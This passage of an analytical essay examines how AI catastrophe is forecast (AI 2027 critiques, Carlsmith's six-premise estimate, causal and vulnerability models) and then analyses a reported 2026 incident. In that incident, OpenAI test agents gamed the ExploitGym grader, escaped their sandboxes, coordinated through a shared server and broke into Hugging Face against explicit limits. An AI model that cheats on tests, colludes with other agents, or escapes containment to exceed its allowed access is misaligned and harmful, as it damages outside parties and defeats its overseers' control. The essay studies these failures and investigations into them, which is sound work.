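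Marcus acknowledges the second ending only in a footnote, but that ending doesn't answer his complaint. The two endings share nearly all their history, so they can show how much depends on the last decisions, but not what happens if AI agents turn out to be unreliable in 2026. Marcus also points out that the forecasts in the scenario's own appendix are less certain than the story. All three allow for superhuman coding to arrive much later, possibly after 2050, and only one gives it an even chance by 2027.

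His calculation is weaker. He supposes that the dark ending needs eight developments, gives each a 5 per cent chance, treats them as independent for simplicity, and gets about 4 in 100 billion. Almost all of that result comes from the 5 per cent:

| Chance of each step, if the earlier ones have happened | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000000004% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 90% | 43% |

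Earlier steps also make later ones more likely. If AI agents become excellent programmers, they are more likely to speed up AI research, which makes the next agent more likely to arrive on time. Someone who thinks the first step has a 5 per cent chance could reasonably give the fourth a 60 per cent chance if the first three happen.

Marcus treats the probability of this one story as the probability of the outcome, which would be a mistake even if the calculation were correct. The same mistake at the packaging plant would be to conclude that injuries in the rollers were unlikely because an oil spill was unlikely to injure anyone on a given shift, when some injury there was very likely within ten years. To show that AI is unlikely to displace humanity, Marcus would need an argument about the other routes too.

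In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis is still useful even if it is unlikely. The scenario had to be as plausible as possible at its chosen level of detail. That is a sensible standard for the writer, but a reader can easily mistake the most plausible story at that level of detail for what will probably happen.

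The obvious remedy is to gather more stories. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun that he and his colleagues hoped to inspire many other people to write their own, and they offered prizes for the best alternatives. If twenty people who disagreed about AI each wrote a story, and in fifteen of them things went wrong because nobody at a company had the authority to stop a deployment, that weakness would deserve attention even if none of the twenty came true. The agreement would still reflect only what the writers find plausible, so it would be worthless if they had copied one another.

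### "Unrealistically smooth"

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees with most of the AI 2027 scenario. In the future he thinks most likely, humans lose control of the planet at about the time the scenario describes. But he calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" because nothing unexpected gets in the way, whereas real projects run into wars, tariffs, terrorist attacks and chief executives who turn out to be criminals.

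He blames the method of repeatedly asking for the most plausible next step, which produces the same overoptimism as a builder's schedule. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of taking one month and a 40 per cent chance of taking three. A planner who assumes the most plausible duration for each step will expect to finish in ten months. Ten one-month steps in a row is the most likely single sequence, but its probability is only 0.6 per cent. The average duration is 18 months, and the chance of finishing within a year is less than 5 per cent.

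Adding a war or a scandal would make the story more realistic in character, but each particular event would make it less likely to come true as written. Harms thinks surprises can delay AI more than they can speed it up, so he puts the median date around 2030 or 2031, even though he considers late 2027 the single most likely time. He also predicts that readers will look back and call the scenario too fast because it left out some unlikely event that happened.

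Kokotajlo and colleagues had made the same distinction, though not prominently. Scott Alexander, who rewrote much of the text to make it more engaging, announced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The year in the scenario's title had presumably shaped people's impressions more than the footnotes had. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's opening explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were later.

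### Late, or wrong?

A forecast of this kind can get the pace wrong, so that the predicted events happen in the predicted order but on different dates. It can also get the sequence wrong, so that some event never happens, happens in a different order, or matters less than something the writer left out. Marcus does not distinguish between these errors. He writes that if good research agents fail to arrive by the end of 2025, everything afterwards is delayed, and also that if any single step fails to happen, the whole scenario falls apart.

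The first evidence came when Kokotajlo's organisation graded its own forecasts for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the quantities it could measure had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Some of the comparisons were:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
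| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The graders got 65 per cent by averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent, with a median of 84. The prediction of how much AI speeds up the writing of AI software got one of the worst scores, largely because the graders had changed their estimate of the starting point. A commenter at Second Thoughts, writing as one of the graders, later explained this and added that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

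An error about pace is easy to correct. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI take over its own development during 2027, a year that began 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, those 21 months become 32, and this step falls between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

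The last row of the table is about sequence. A company nine months ahead can stop for half a year to examine a worrying system and still be in front, but a company one month ahead can't. With the shorter lead, OpenBrain would no longer control which of the scenario's two endings happens. When Harms reviewed the scenario, he had objected to the single leader because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results, which keeps rival companies close together. Lengthening the timeline doesn't correct that mistake.

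The good qualitative grades are also weaker evidence than they look. The forecasters marked their own work, and they admit that one passage they marked correct was already true when they published it. More importantly, 2025 belongs to the part of the scenario that extended existing trends. The scenario correctly predicted an agent that books a holiday and struggles to find users, but that is little evidence about whether a later agent would deceive its makers. All the steps that lead from a fast-growing industry to a catastrophe are in the ungraded part.

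### Six steps to five per cent

Writers who avoid vivid stories and multiply probabilities can make the opposite mistake. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to catastrophe into six premises. On this route, AI systems with badly chosen objectives gain power over people because power is useful for nearly any objective. By an existential catastrophe he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

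| Premise, for the years up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
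| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he said it had risen above 10 per cent. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they are more useful now as an example of the method than as an estimate of the risk.

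His revision shows how sensitive such products are to small changes in each probability. Raising the first five probabilities to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent would double the total. None of these changes exceeds 12 percentage points, a difference most people would hardly notice when discussing a single premise.

Carlsmith lists three ways in which a long chain of premises can mislead. One is that people find it difficult to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true, so they treat the later ones as less connected than they are. Take six steps, each with a 50 per cent chance when considered alone. If they are independent, all six happen with a probability of 1.6 per cent. Now suppose that the world is equally likely to be of a dangerous kind, in which each step has a 90 per cent chance, or of a safe kind, in which each has a 10 per cent chance. Each step still has a 50 per cent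 chance overall, but the chance of all six is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^6 + 0.5 \times 0.1^6 \approx 0.27.$$

The probability is 17 times higher because one unknown fact affects every step, much as one overstretched organisation weakened all three barriers. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one takes the earlier steps into account. In this example, the second step has an 82 per cent chance once the first has happened, and the third has an 89 per cent chance after the first two. Someone who assigns 50 per cent to every step because each sounds like a toss-up will badly underestimate the risk.

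The number of premises can also distort the answer. If people are reluctant to assign any claim about the future a probability above 90 per cent, a critic could lower Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1 per cent to 1.8 per cent by adding ten near-certain premises to his list. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5 per cent. He doubts that this removes much of the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. Using very few premises can also mislead, since a single broad claim can hide several things that all have to go wrong.

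The third problem is that the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. AI systems might escape into use by accident even though nobody wanted to deploy them, or a researcher might build one out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, if those probabilities are right, and it leaves out other dangers from AI. He would add only a percentage point or two for the routes that don't fit his premises, and writes that he would be much less worried if one of the premises were false. Someone who thinks that most of the danger comes from other routes would add far more.

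None of this makes a high estimate correct, but it does mean that Marcus's and Carlsmith's calculations need the same two checks: whether each probability takes account of the earlier steps, and how many other routes lead to the same harm. Marcus's calculation fails both, while Carlsmith tried to pass the first and said that the product of his probabilities did not pass the second.

### Arrows that can be skipped

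A diagram can show other routes directly. In *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe*, MichaelA, Shovelain and Kristoffersson (2020) start with a chain for dangerous technology in which someone develops hazardous information, it spreads, someone uses it, harm follows, civilisation collapses, and humanity never recovers. They then add arrows that skip steps. Military scientists might release a pathogen they had developed themselves, without the information spreading first. A laboratory accident could cause harm without the information spreading or anyone using it deliberately. A physics experiment that went badly enough could cause existential catastrophe at once, without civilisation collapsing first.

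A precaution is less effective when a disaster can also happen by a route that bypasses it. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 per cent from information that spreads, 0.5 per cent from the developers themselves and 0.5 per cent from accidents. Perfect secrecy would roughly halve the total risk, but an analyst who considered only the original chain, in which information spreads, would expect secrecy to remove it. For the same reason, seed banks can help people recover from a collapse but are no use if a catastrophe leaves no survivors.

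The paths also converge. An asteroid and an engineered virus call for very different prevention, but MichaelA and colleagues point out that the same measures can help in both cases once people start dying. A well-stocked refuge is useful whatever the cause. Their diagrams were not designed for slow catastrophes, feedback between steps or one disaster that makes another more likely. They also lack probabilities, so they show that a bypass exists but not whether it matters.

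Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws flowcharts for six dangers. Each has a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, then an event that releases it, then a consequence. The flowcharts also indicate where precautions could go:

| Risk | Event | Where precautions could go |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Somebody releases an agent | Limits on the AI model; defences against pandemics |
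| Cyberattack | Somebody attacks | Limits on the model; cyber defence; damage limitation |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI builds weapons | Mostly before anyone builds the AI |
| Gradual loss of control | AI displaces human labour | Mostly afterwards, in how society adapts |
| Environmental damage | Carbon-intensive energy use grows | Efficiency; clean energy; carbon removal |
| War from an AI race | "Could be triggered by any event" | Relations between states |

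The last row is unusual for a causal chain because its trigger is blank. Chin puts an unstable international situation where the other rows have a technology, and explains that small, unexpected events could set off a war. Leaving the trigger blank implicitly assumes that nearly any trigger would be enough, which historians dispute in the case of 1914. Chin also admits that each flowchart represents one scenario and doesn't cover a significant share of the ways a risk could unfold.

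In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are stricter about what an arrow means. The arrows in their diagrams of spreading failure stand for "possible influences rather than deterministic transitions", and the sequence can branch, stop or reverse. They insist that every arrow needs its own argument. For example, good evidence that AI could cause a blackout is not evidence that the blackout would bring down a civilisation, let alone that its survivors could never rebuild.

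They also object to multiplying every factor together in one general formula for AI risk. If a formula multiplies an AI's capability by its autonomy, its access to other systems and several other factors, a zero anywhere makes the whole risk zero. A person who uses an AI to do harm may need no autonomy from it at all. Their own accounting keeps the routes apart. If $C$ is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI and $Q$ is the chance of avoiding permanent loss once $C$ has happened, the probability of permanent loss is

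$$P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(\text{permanent loss without } C).$$

The second term covers a future in which people slowly hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back, and no disaster ever occurs. A causal chain that begins with a disaster leaves this term out.

The formula also shows how a precaution can lower the risk of permanent loss while raising the share of catastrophes that are permanent. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and that a tenth of such catastrophes would be permanent. A new precaution halves the chance of catastrophe but prevents only a fifth of the permanent ones. The permanent share then rises from 10 to 16 per cent, which sounds like a failure, but the total risk of permanent loss by this route falls from 1 to 0.8 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki supply no numbers. They show what somebody would have to establish before any number meant much, but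 leave most of that work undone.

### What turns a shock into a catastrophe

All these diagrams begin with a danger and trace what it leads to. Researchers on natural disasters often begin instead with the people who could be harmed. They distinguish the *hazard*, such as an earthquake, from *exposure*, which is who and what the hazard can reach, and from *vulnerability*, which is how badly it harms what it reaches. The same earthquake harms no one in an empty desert, does little damage in a city of strong buildings and does terrible damage in a city of weak ones.

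At the Key Bridge, off-course ships were the hazard, a pier beside the shipping channel was the exposure, and weak concrete without proper protection was the vulnerability. As in the model with many triggers, reducing vulnerability can help whatever the trigger is.

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas brought this division to the study of human extinction in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They argued that the field had concentrated on spectacular hazards, each with its own origin and path to disaster, and had therefore considered too few kinds of policy. A society might also end in a "boring" apocalypse, through a combination of weaknesses and moderate shocks that nobody would call existential individually. They thought that efforts to remove the direct hazards could even make things worse by drawing attention away from such weaknesses.

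*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), by Shahar Avin and colleagues, sorts scenarios by which critical system they damage, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or contain it. An asteroid strike, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war have different causes, but each could fill the upper atmosphere with dust or soot, block sunlight and ruin harvests far away. A country that could feed itself through two dark years would be better prepared for all three without needing to know which was coming.

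Sorting scenarios in this way doesn't reveal their probabilities, and some categories are broad enough to include almost anything. For example, almost every disaster involves a failure to prevent it. The classification is most useful when different triggers damage the same system, because it then identifies something specific to protect.

Hazard and vulnerability are harder to separate when both come from the same source. An earthquake doesn't depend on how people build, but a financial crash, a war or an accident with a new technology comes from within human society. In *Systemic Contributions to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that much of the worst risk arises from the structure of the global system. Competition between states could lead them to build dangerous AI quickly and also leave them too suspicious to cooperate when it goes wrong. Competition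 would then cause both the hazard and the vulnerability, so analysts could no longer estimate the two separately.

### Harm that builds up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She calls the usual view *decisive* because it expects one overwhelming event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. She quotes the existential-risk philosopher Toby Ord, who describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Her alternative is *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms from AI, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, add up until they pass a critical threshold. In Chin's summary, these harms wear down a society's resilience until some critical event sets off the catastrophe.

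A simple model shows what the accumulative view needs. Suppose AI adds 5 points of damage to a society's institutions every year, the society repairs 10 per cent of the existing damage each year, and it collapses at 60 points. Damage levels off at 50, where repairs match new damage, so accumulation alone never causes collapse. But the society becomes more fragile as damage builds up. It could survive a sudden shock of 50 points after two years, but a shock of 15 would destroy it after 22 years.

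If the society repairs only 5 per cent of the damage a year, it reaches 60 points after about 18 years, even without a shock. The outcome depends on the rate of repair as much as on the harm. A long list of small harms from AI is not evidence of accumulative risk until someone shows that the harms last and weaken the same institutions. Societies have absorbed many harms from new technologies, and supporters of the accumulative view have to explain why those from AI would be harder to repair.

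Chin's historical example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. An official investigation traced it to one very large sell order and the automated trading that followed. The order triggered the crash, but traders had spent years handing decisions to algorithms that could react to one another in seconds. The crash therefore fits the pattern of slow change followed by sudden failure, but it is a poor precedent for permanent loss because the market recovered so quickly.

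A historian writing after an accumulative catastrophe could easily describe the final event as decisive. If Kasirzadeh is right, a historian who started the causal chain at that event would identify the wrong problem.

### Can anyone measure vulnerability?

The most practical objection is that vulnerability is hard to measure. Engineers can calculate the strength of a bridge pier and compare many bridges across the United States, but there is only one global civilisation, and it has no record of previous collapses from which to estimate a rate. If researchers define vulnerability as whatever would let a shock become a catastrophe, the claim that vulnerability causes catastrophes is true by definition and useless for prevention. Reason's concept of latent conditions faced the same difficulty. Safety-climate questionnaires at least cover many workplaces, but they predict ordinary injuries only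 weakly.

Particular weaknesses are easier to measure than vulnerability in general. People can count the weeks of food in storage, time how long engineers take to restart a power grid after a total failure, or test whether hospitals can work without the internet. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that protective arrangements may all rely on the same communications or sources of information, so that counting them means little. Inspectors can check whether safeguards share such dependencies without a theory of how civilisations end.

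Such measurements are better for comparing levels of safety than for estimating total risk. They can show that a country with three months of food is safer than it was with one month's supply, but nobody can convert this into a probability of survival. Hazard scenarios have no great advantage here, because the probabilities in Carlsmith's table are also personal judgments, but a grain stockpile already exists and can be weighed.

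A weakness also has to be specific enough to act on. Low trust in institutions may well make pandemics, wars and financial crises worse, but no one knows how to raise trust much within a year. Researchers who look for general vulnerabilities can easily end up listing most of the world's problems.

### Hazards too large to absorb

Some hazards, such as a large enough asteroid, would overwhelm any society, however much food it had stored. If a trigger is almost certain to end in disaster and no affordable precaution can lower that chance, the only useful measure is to prevent the trigger, in this case by finding the asteroid early and deflecting it. The causal chain in such cases is short, and analysing vulnerability wastes time.

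A hostile and very capable AI might belong in the same category, for a reason that doesn't apply to asteroids. Carlsmith points out that contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to stop it. It could look for a path on which every barrier was weak, which would make it a common cause of the barriers' failure. This is why Chin's flowchart for a sudden loss of control puts nearly all the precautions before anyone builds such a system.

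Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts human extinction from AI has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, even though people live in widely separated places and in very different conditions. Showing that an AI is very intelligent, or that it could cause an unprecedented disaster, isn't enough. They leave open whether such an AI could be contained, but think anyone who says it couldn't be still has to make the case.

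Carlsmith's own argument leaves room for society to resist. His fourth premise already includes more than $1 trillion of damage from AI systems seeking power, but he gives only a 40 per cent chance to the fifth, that this damage then grows into permanent loss of human control. In the other 60 per cent of cases, people contain the systems, pass laws, ban some products or otherwise recover in time. The fifth premise is therefore partly an estimate of how vulnerable society is. If better preparation cut it from 40 to 20 per cent, his overall probability of catastrophe would halve, just as it would if the chance that anyone can build such systems by 2070 were halved.

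## The 2026 AI agent breaches: rogue systems or weak organisations?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Most accounts of AI escaping human control are still forecasts, but this was a limited case of it actually happening, and it left detailed records.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, but all could fetch software packages from the same internal server.

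Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers events from April to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on the week of the breach. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long.

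### From a missing file to Hugging Face

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note on the package server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. Over the next two months agents repeatedly got past the technical limits OpenAI relied on to contain them.

| Date | What agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
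|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the open internet | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the package server | Responders followed an alert to an ExploitGym run and its message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server, which went down | Responders found the intrusion, withdrew a shared login and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages |
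| 7–8 July | Got online again and started new message boards | Resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset, then broke into the company | Did not detect the intrusion |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |

By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

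The people who investigated the alert on 27 June knew that agents were using the server as a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage a week later were not aware of the board or its significance. They knew that something had taken over a server. They closed the route it had used, reported the flaw to the company that makes the server's software, and let the tests start again.

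OpenAI learned indirectly what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's network, and the following day responders found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

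OpenAI notes that the attack on its own network did not contribute to the one on Hugging Face. A causal chain that ended at Hugging Face would therefore leave out the event that led OpenAI to the culprit. Hugging Face had the server's name and would probably have made the connection eventually, but by then the agents would have spent longer inside OpenAI's systems.

### What could easily have been different

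The 14 exposed logins look less like a stroke of bad luck given that an agent had already found and used an exposed Hugging Face login on 13 May, and other agents found six more on 26 May. Without the 14 logins, the agents could not have entered when and how they did. But if somebody had taken down the dataset containing them, the agents would probably have found other logins.

The choice of victim was more contingent. Hugging Face's systems had flaws that let the agents go much further than an ordinary user could, and without those flaws the damage would have been small. The agents might then have tried somewhere else. On 9 July, two days before they broke into Hugging Face, they had taken control of an application that another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud platform. They had therefore already breached an outside party when a breach of Hugging Face still depended on several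 details.

The agents' motive depended on a misunderstanding about how they would be graded. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without doing the task. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained each answer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this grader, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers on 9 July and received full marks.

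If the agents had understood the test correctly, they would have had little reason to target Hugging Face that week. That makes the breach highly contingent, but this is little comfort, because a laboratory that did check how agents got their answers would have given them the same motive even without a misunderstanding.

It mattered much less which agent took the first step. The agent that founded the main message board didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and with so many, even very rare behaviour becomes likely. Suppose that 20,000 agents run independently and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a breakout. The chance that at least one does so is

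$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86.$$

Making each agent a hundred times less likely to start one lowers this to 2 per cent, but for a company that ran fifty such tests, the probability would be back up to 63 per cent.

Luck also limited the damage. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues' analysis had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. As with other near misses, the mild outcome would be evidence of safety only if a safeguard had produced it, and OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack.

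### The repair of 5 July

OpenAI removed part of the causal chain and unintentionally learned what would happen without it, whereas historians can only imagine how the war of 1914 might have been different without the assassination.

On 5 and 6 July it blocked the known route to administrator rights, stopped new work from using the shared login and wiped the message board. On 6 July the repairs seemed to hold, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. The tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC agents were on the internet again by another route, and that afternoon they had a new message board.

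The repair was a sensible response to the sequence of events that had taken down the server, but it left in place a very persistent model, tasks that the model couldn't solve, and a server shared by agents in separate sandboxes. Agents found another way out in less than a day. This is unusually direct evidence that the breakout did not depend on one chain of events, though it comes from a single repetition and does not cover the attack on Hugging Face that followed.

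If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June, the breach might still have happened. It did stop the tests eight days later, and they led to a breach soon after it restarted them. A pause would have helped if someone had used it to ask why agents were writing to one another.

### What training had rewarded

No person directed the attack, so the agents' tendencies were a but-for cause. OpenAI lists four: cheating on tests, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on one another's goals.

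The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of this difference is expected, because an agent that has finished its task has no reason to ask for help. Even so, if OpenAI had removed the 198 tasks beforehand, or had trained its models to report that a task looked broken, far fewer agents would have looked for a way round the test.

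Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, describes one agent that held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it considered this unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. A few agents refused, including one that wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left.

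These tendencies came at least partly from training. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found agents that had earned rewards by tampering with their environment, such as one that copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate. In a run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents did more of this probing and shared data with one another more often as training went on.

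That model was in training in May and June, when the message board and the forbidden internet access both existed. The open server therefore gave agents a route out and was also part of the environment in which they learned to look for one. This common cause makes it hard to separate the breach into a technical part and an organisational part. If the team that noticed the board in May had got it closed, the July agents would have had fewer openings and perhaps less inclination to use them.

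The "perhaps" is needed because OpenAI's graphs show that the behaviour increased, but not why. OpenAI thinks the habit of leaving messages began with legitimate training in teamwork, which might have produced it without any message board.

Experiments could settle some of this, because investigators can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and change one condition, which most accident investigators cannot do. OpenAI did so after the breach and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven of 700 agents if each had acted independently. Because most joined an attack that others had started, the result might instead have been no attack or, if one of the seven was persuasive,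 a large one.

Wijk and colleagues could not run such experiments on the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. That was a reasonable precaution, but it kept them from examining the best evidence.

### Who could have stopped it

The missed warnings are the easiest organisational failures to see and to exaggerate. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but writes "should have" in its blog post of the same day. Metz and Stone quote the milder wording in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

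It seems fair to say that the team that saw forbidden internet access in late May should have acted on it. The agents had broken an explicit restriction, which was enough to show that the sandbox was not working, even if nobody could foresee what would happen at Hugging Face. The decision on 27 June is harder to judge. The on-call staff were watching a test in which agents were supposed to attack software, so aggressive behaviour was not surprising in itself. A fair verdict would also require knowing how many similar alerts in the preceding months had come to nothing.

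Shared infrastructure is more plausibly a but-for cause of an attack on this scale. If each agent had used its own copy of the package server, one agent might still have reached the internet, but hundreds could not have pooled their discoveries on a shared server. Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably would not have reached. The agents sometimes communicated through outside services, so separate package servers would have made cooperation harder but not impossible.

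OpenAI also had a safeguard that it did not use on these tests. In many training runs and most internal coding work, an automated monitor reads the models' written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had by then tuned the monitor on the kinds of behaviour seen in the breach. An alert also prevents harm only if people then stop the activity. On 27 June an alert worked, and people investigated it and correctly identified the source, but the run continued. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts addresses this problem more directly by requiring responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

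In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own evidence fits that description badly, because all three conditions were present for weeks and so did not need much luck to coincide. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be persistent, and message boards had existed on its servers since May.

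### The quarrel over "rogue"

When OpenAI first announced the breach, some critics objected to describing the AI as acting on its own. WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who thought this wording made OpenAI look less responsible than it was. He pointed out that people had decided to turn the safeguards off.

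Cools is right about the safeguards, and the later reports identify more human decisions, including the one to let the run continue in June. But he also said that the system had followed specific instructions in its prompt, and the evidence now contradicts this. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions told each agent to use only one particular weakness in its assigned target. The agents discussed this limit at length and went to great trouble to get around it.

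Both descriptions can therefore be true. The disagreement is largely about which comparison matters, as in Mackie's example of skin cancer. People will look to the agents to explain why these ones attacked Hugging Face when a few in the same conditions refused, but to the company to explain why agents with such tendencies had a way out and eight weeks to use it. Calling the agents "rogue" does harm when it leads people to think that explaining why they attacked also explains why they had the opportunity.

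METR mostly pursues the first question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that developers log such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations into the worst. The researchers would find out what motives drove the agents, trace them to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. They would need to run the models, search the training data and interview staff. They might also run a literal but-for test by retraining a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

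This would be a large improvement on what happened in August. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigation's scope excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the safeguards and the company's response. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence" instead. But even METR's full list of questions, as The Decoder gives it, is about agents and their training. It includes which safeguards were active, but not why a warning in May went no further. An inquiry limited to those questions could fully explain the agents' behaviour without helping to prevent another company from ignoring its own on-call staff.

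California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has pursued the second question in court. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that he argues the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed test environment and without enough oversight. Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley has called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes demands for information from both parties. These are allegations and questions, not official findings.

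Whether the breach was foreseeable depends on how it is described and who was supposed to foresee it. From late May, at least one team at OpenAI could foresee that agents would get online again. It is much less clear that anyone could foresee hundreds of agents cooperating against a named company over a grader that did not exist. A court could reasonably find the first kind of foresight sufficient, just as a mechanic who removes a machine's safety guard can be held responsible for an injury without having predicted which worker would be hurt.

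If Bonta wins, developers will have a financial reason to fix any weakness that lets agents escape, whichever agent finds it, but also a reason to keep fewer written records. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a related worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and say this worry influenced some of their drafting decisions.

OpenAI accepts parts of both readings. It plans to train models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unknown agents, isolate sandboxes more strictly, monitor more of its research, and make clear who can halt a run. These measures address more than blocking one flaw in a package server would, since that helps only against agents that use the flaw. Giving on-call staff a duty to stop activity they can't explain could help with agents that misbehave in new ways. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting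 harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect that better security controls alone won't be enough as agents become more capable, and the failed repair of 5 July supports this view.

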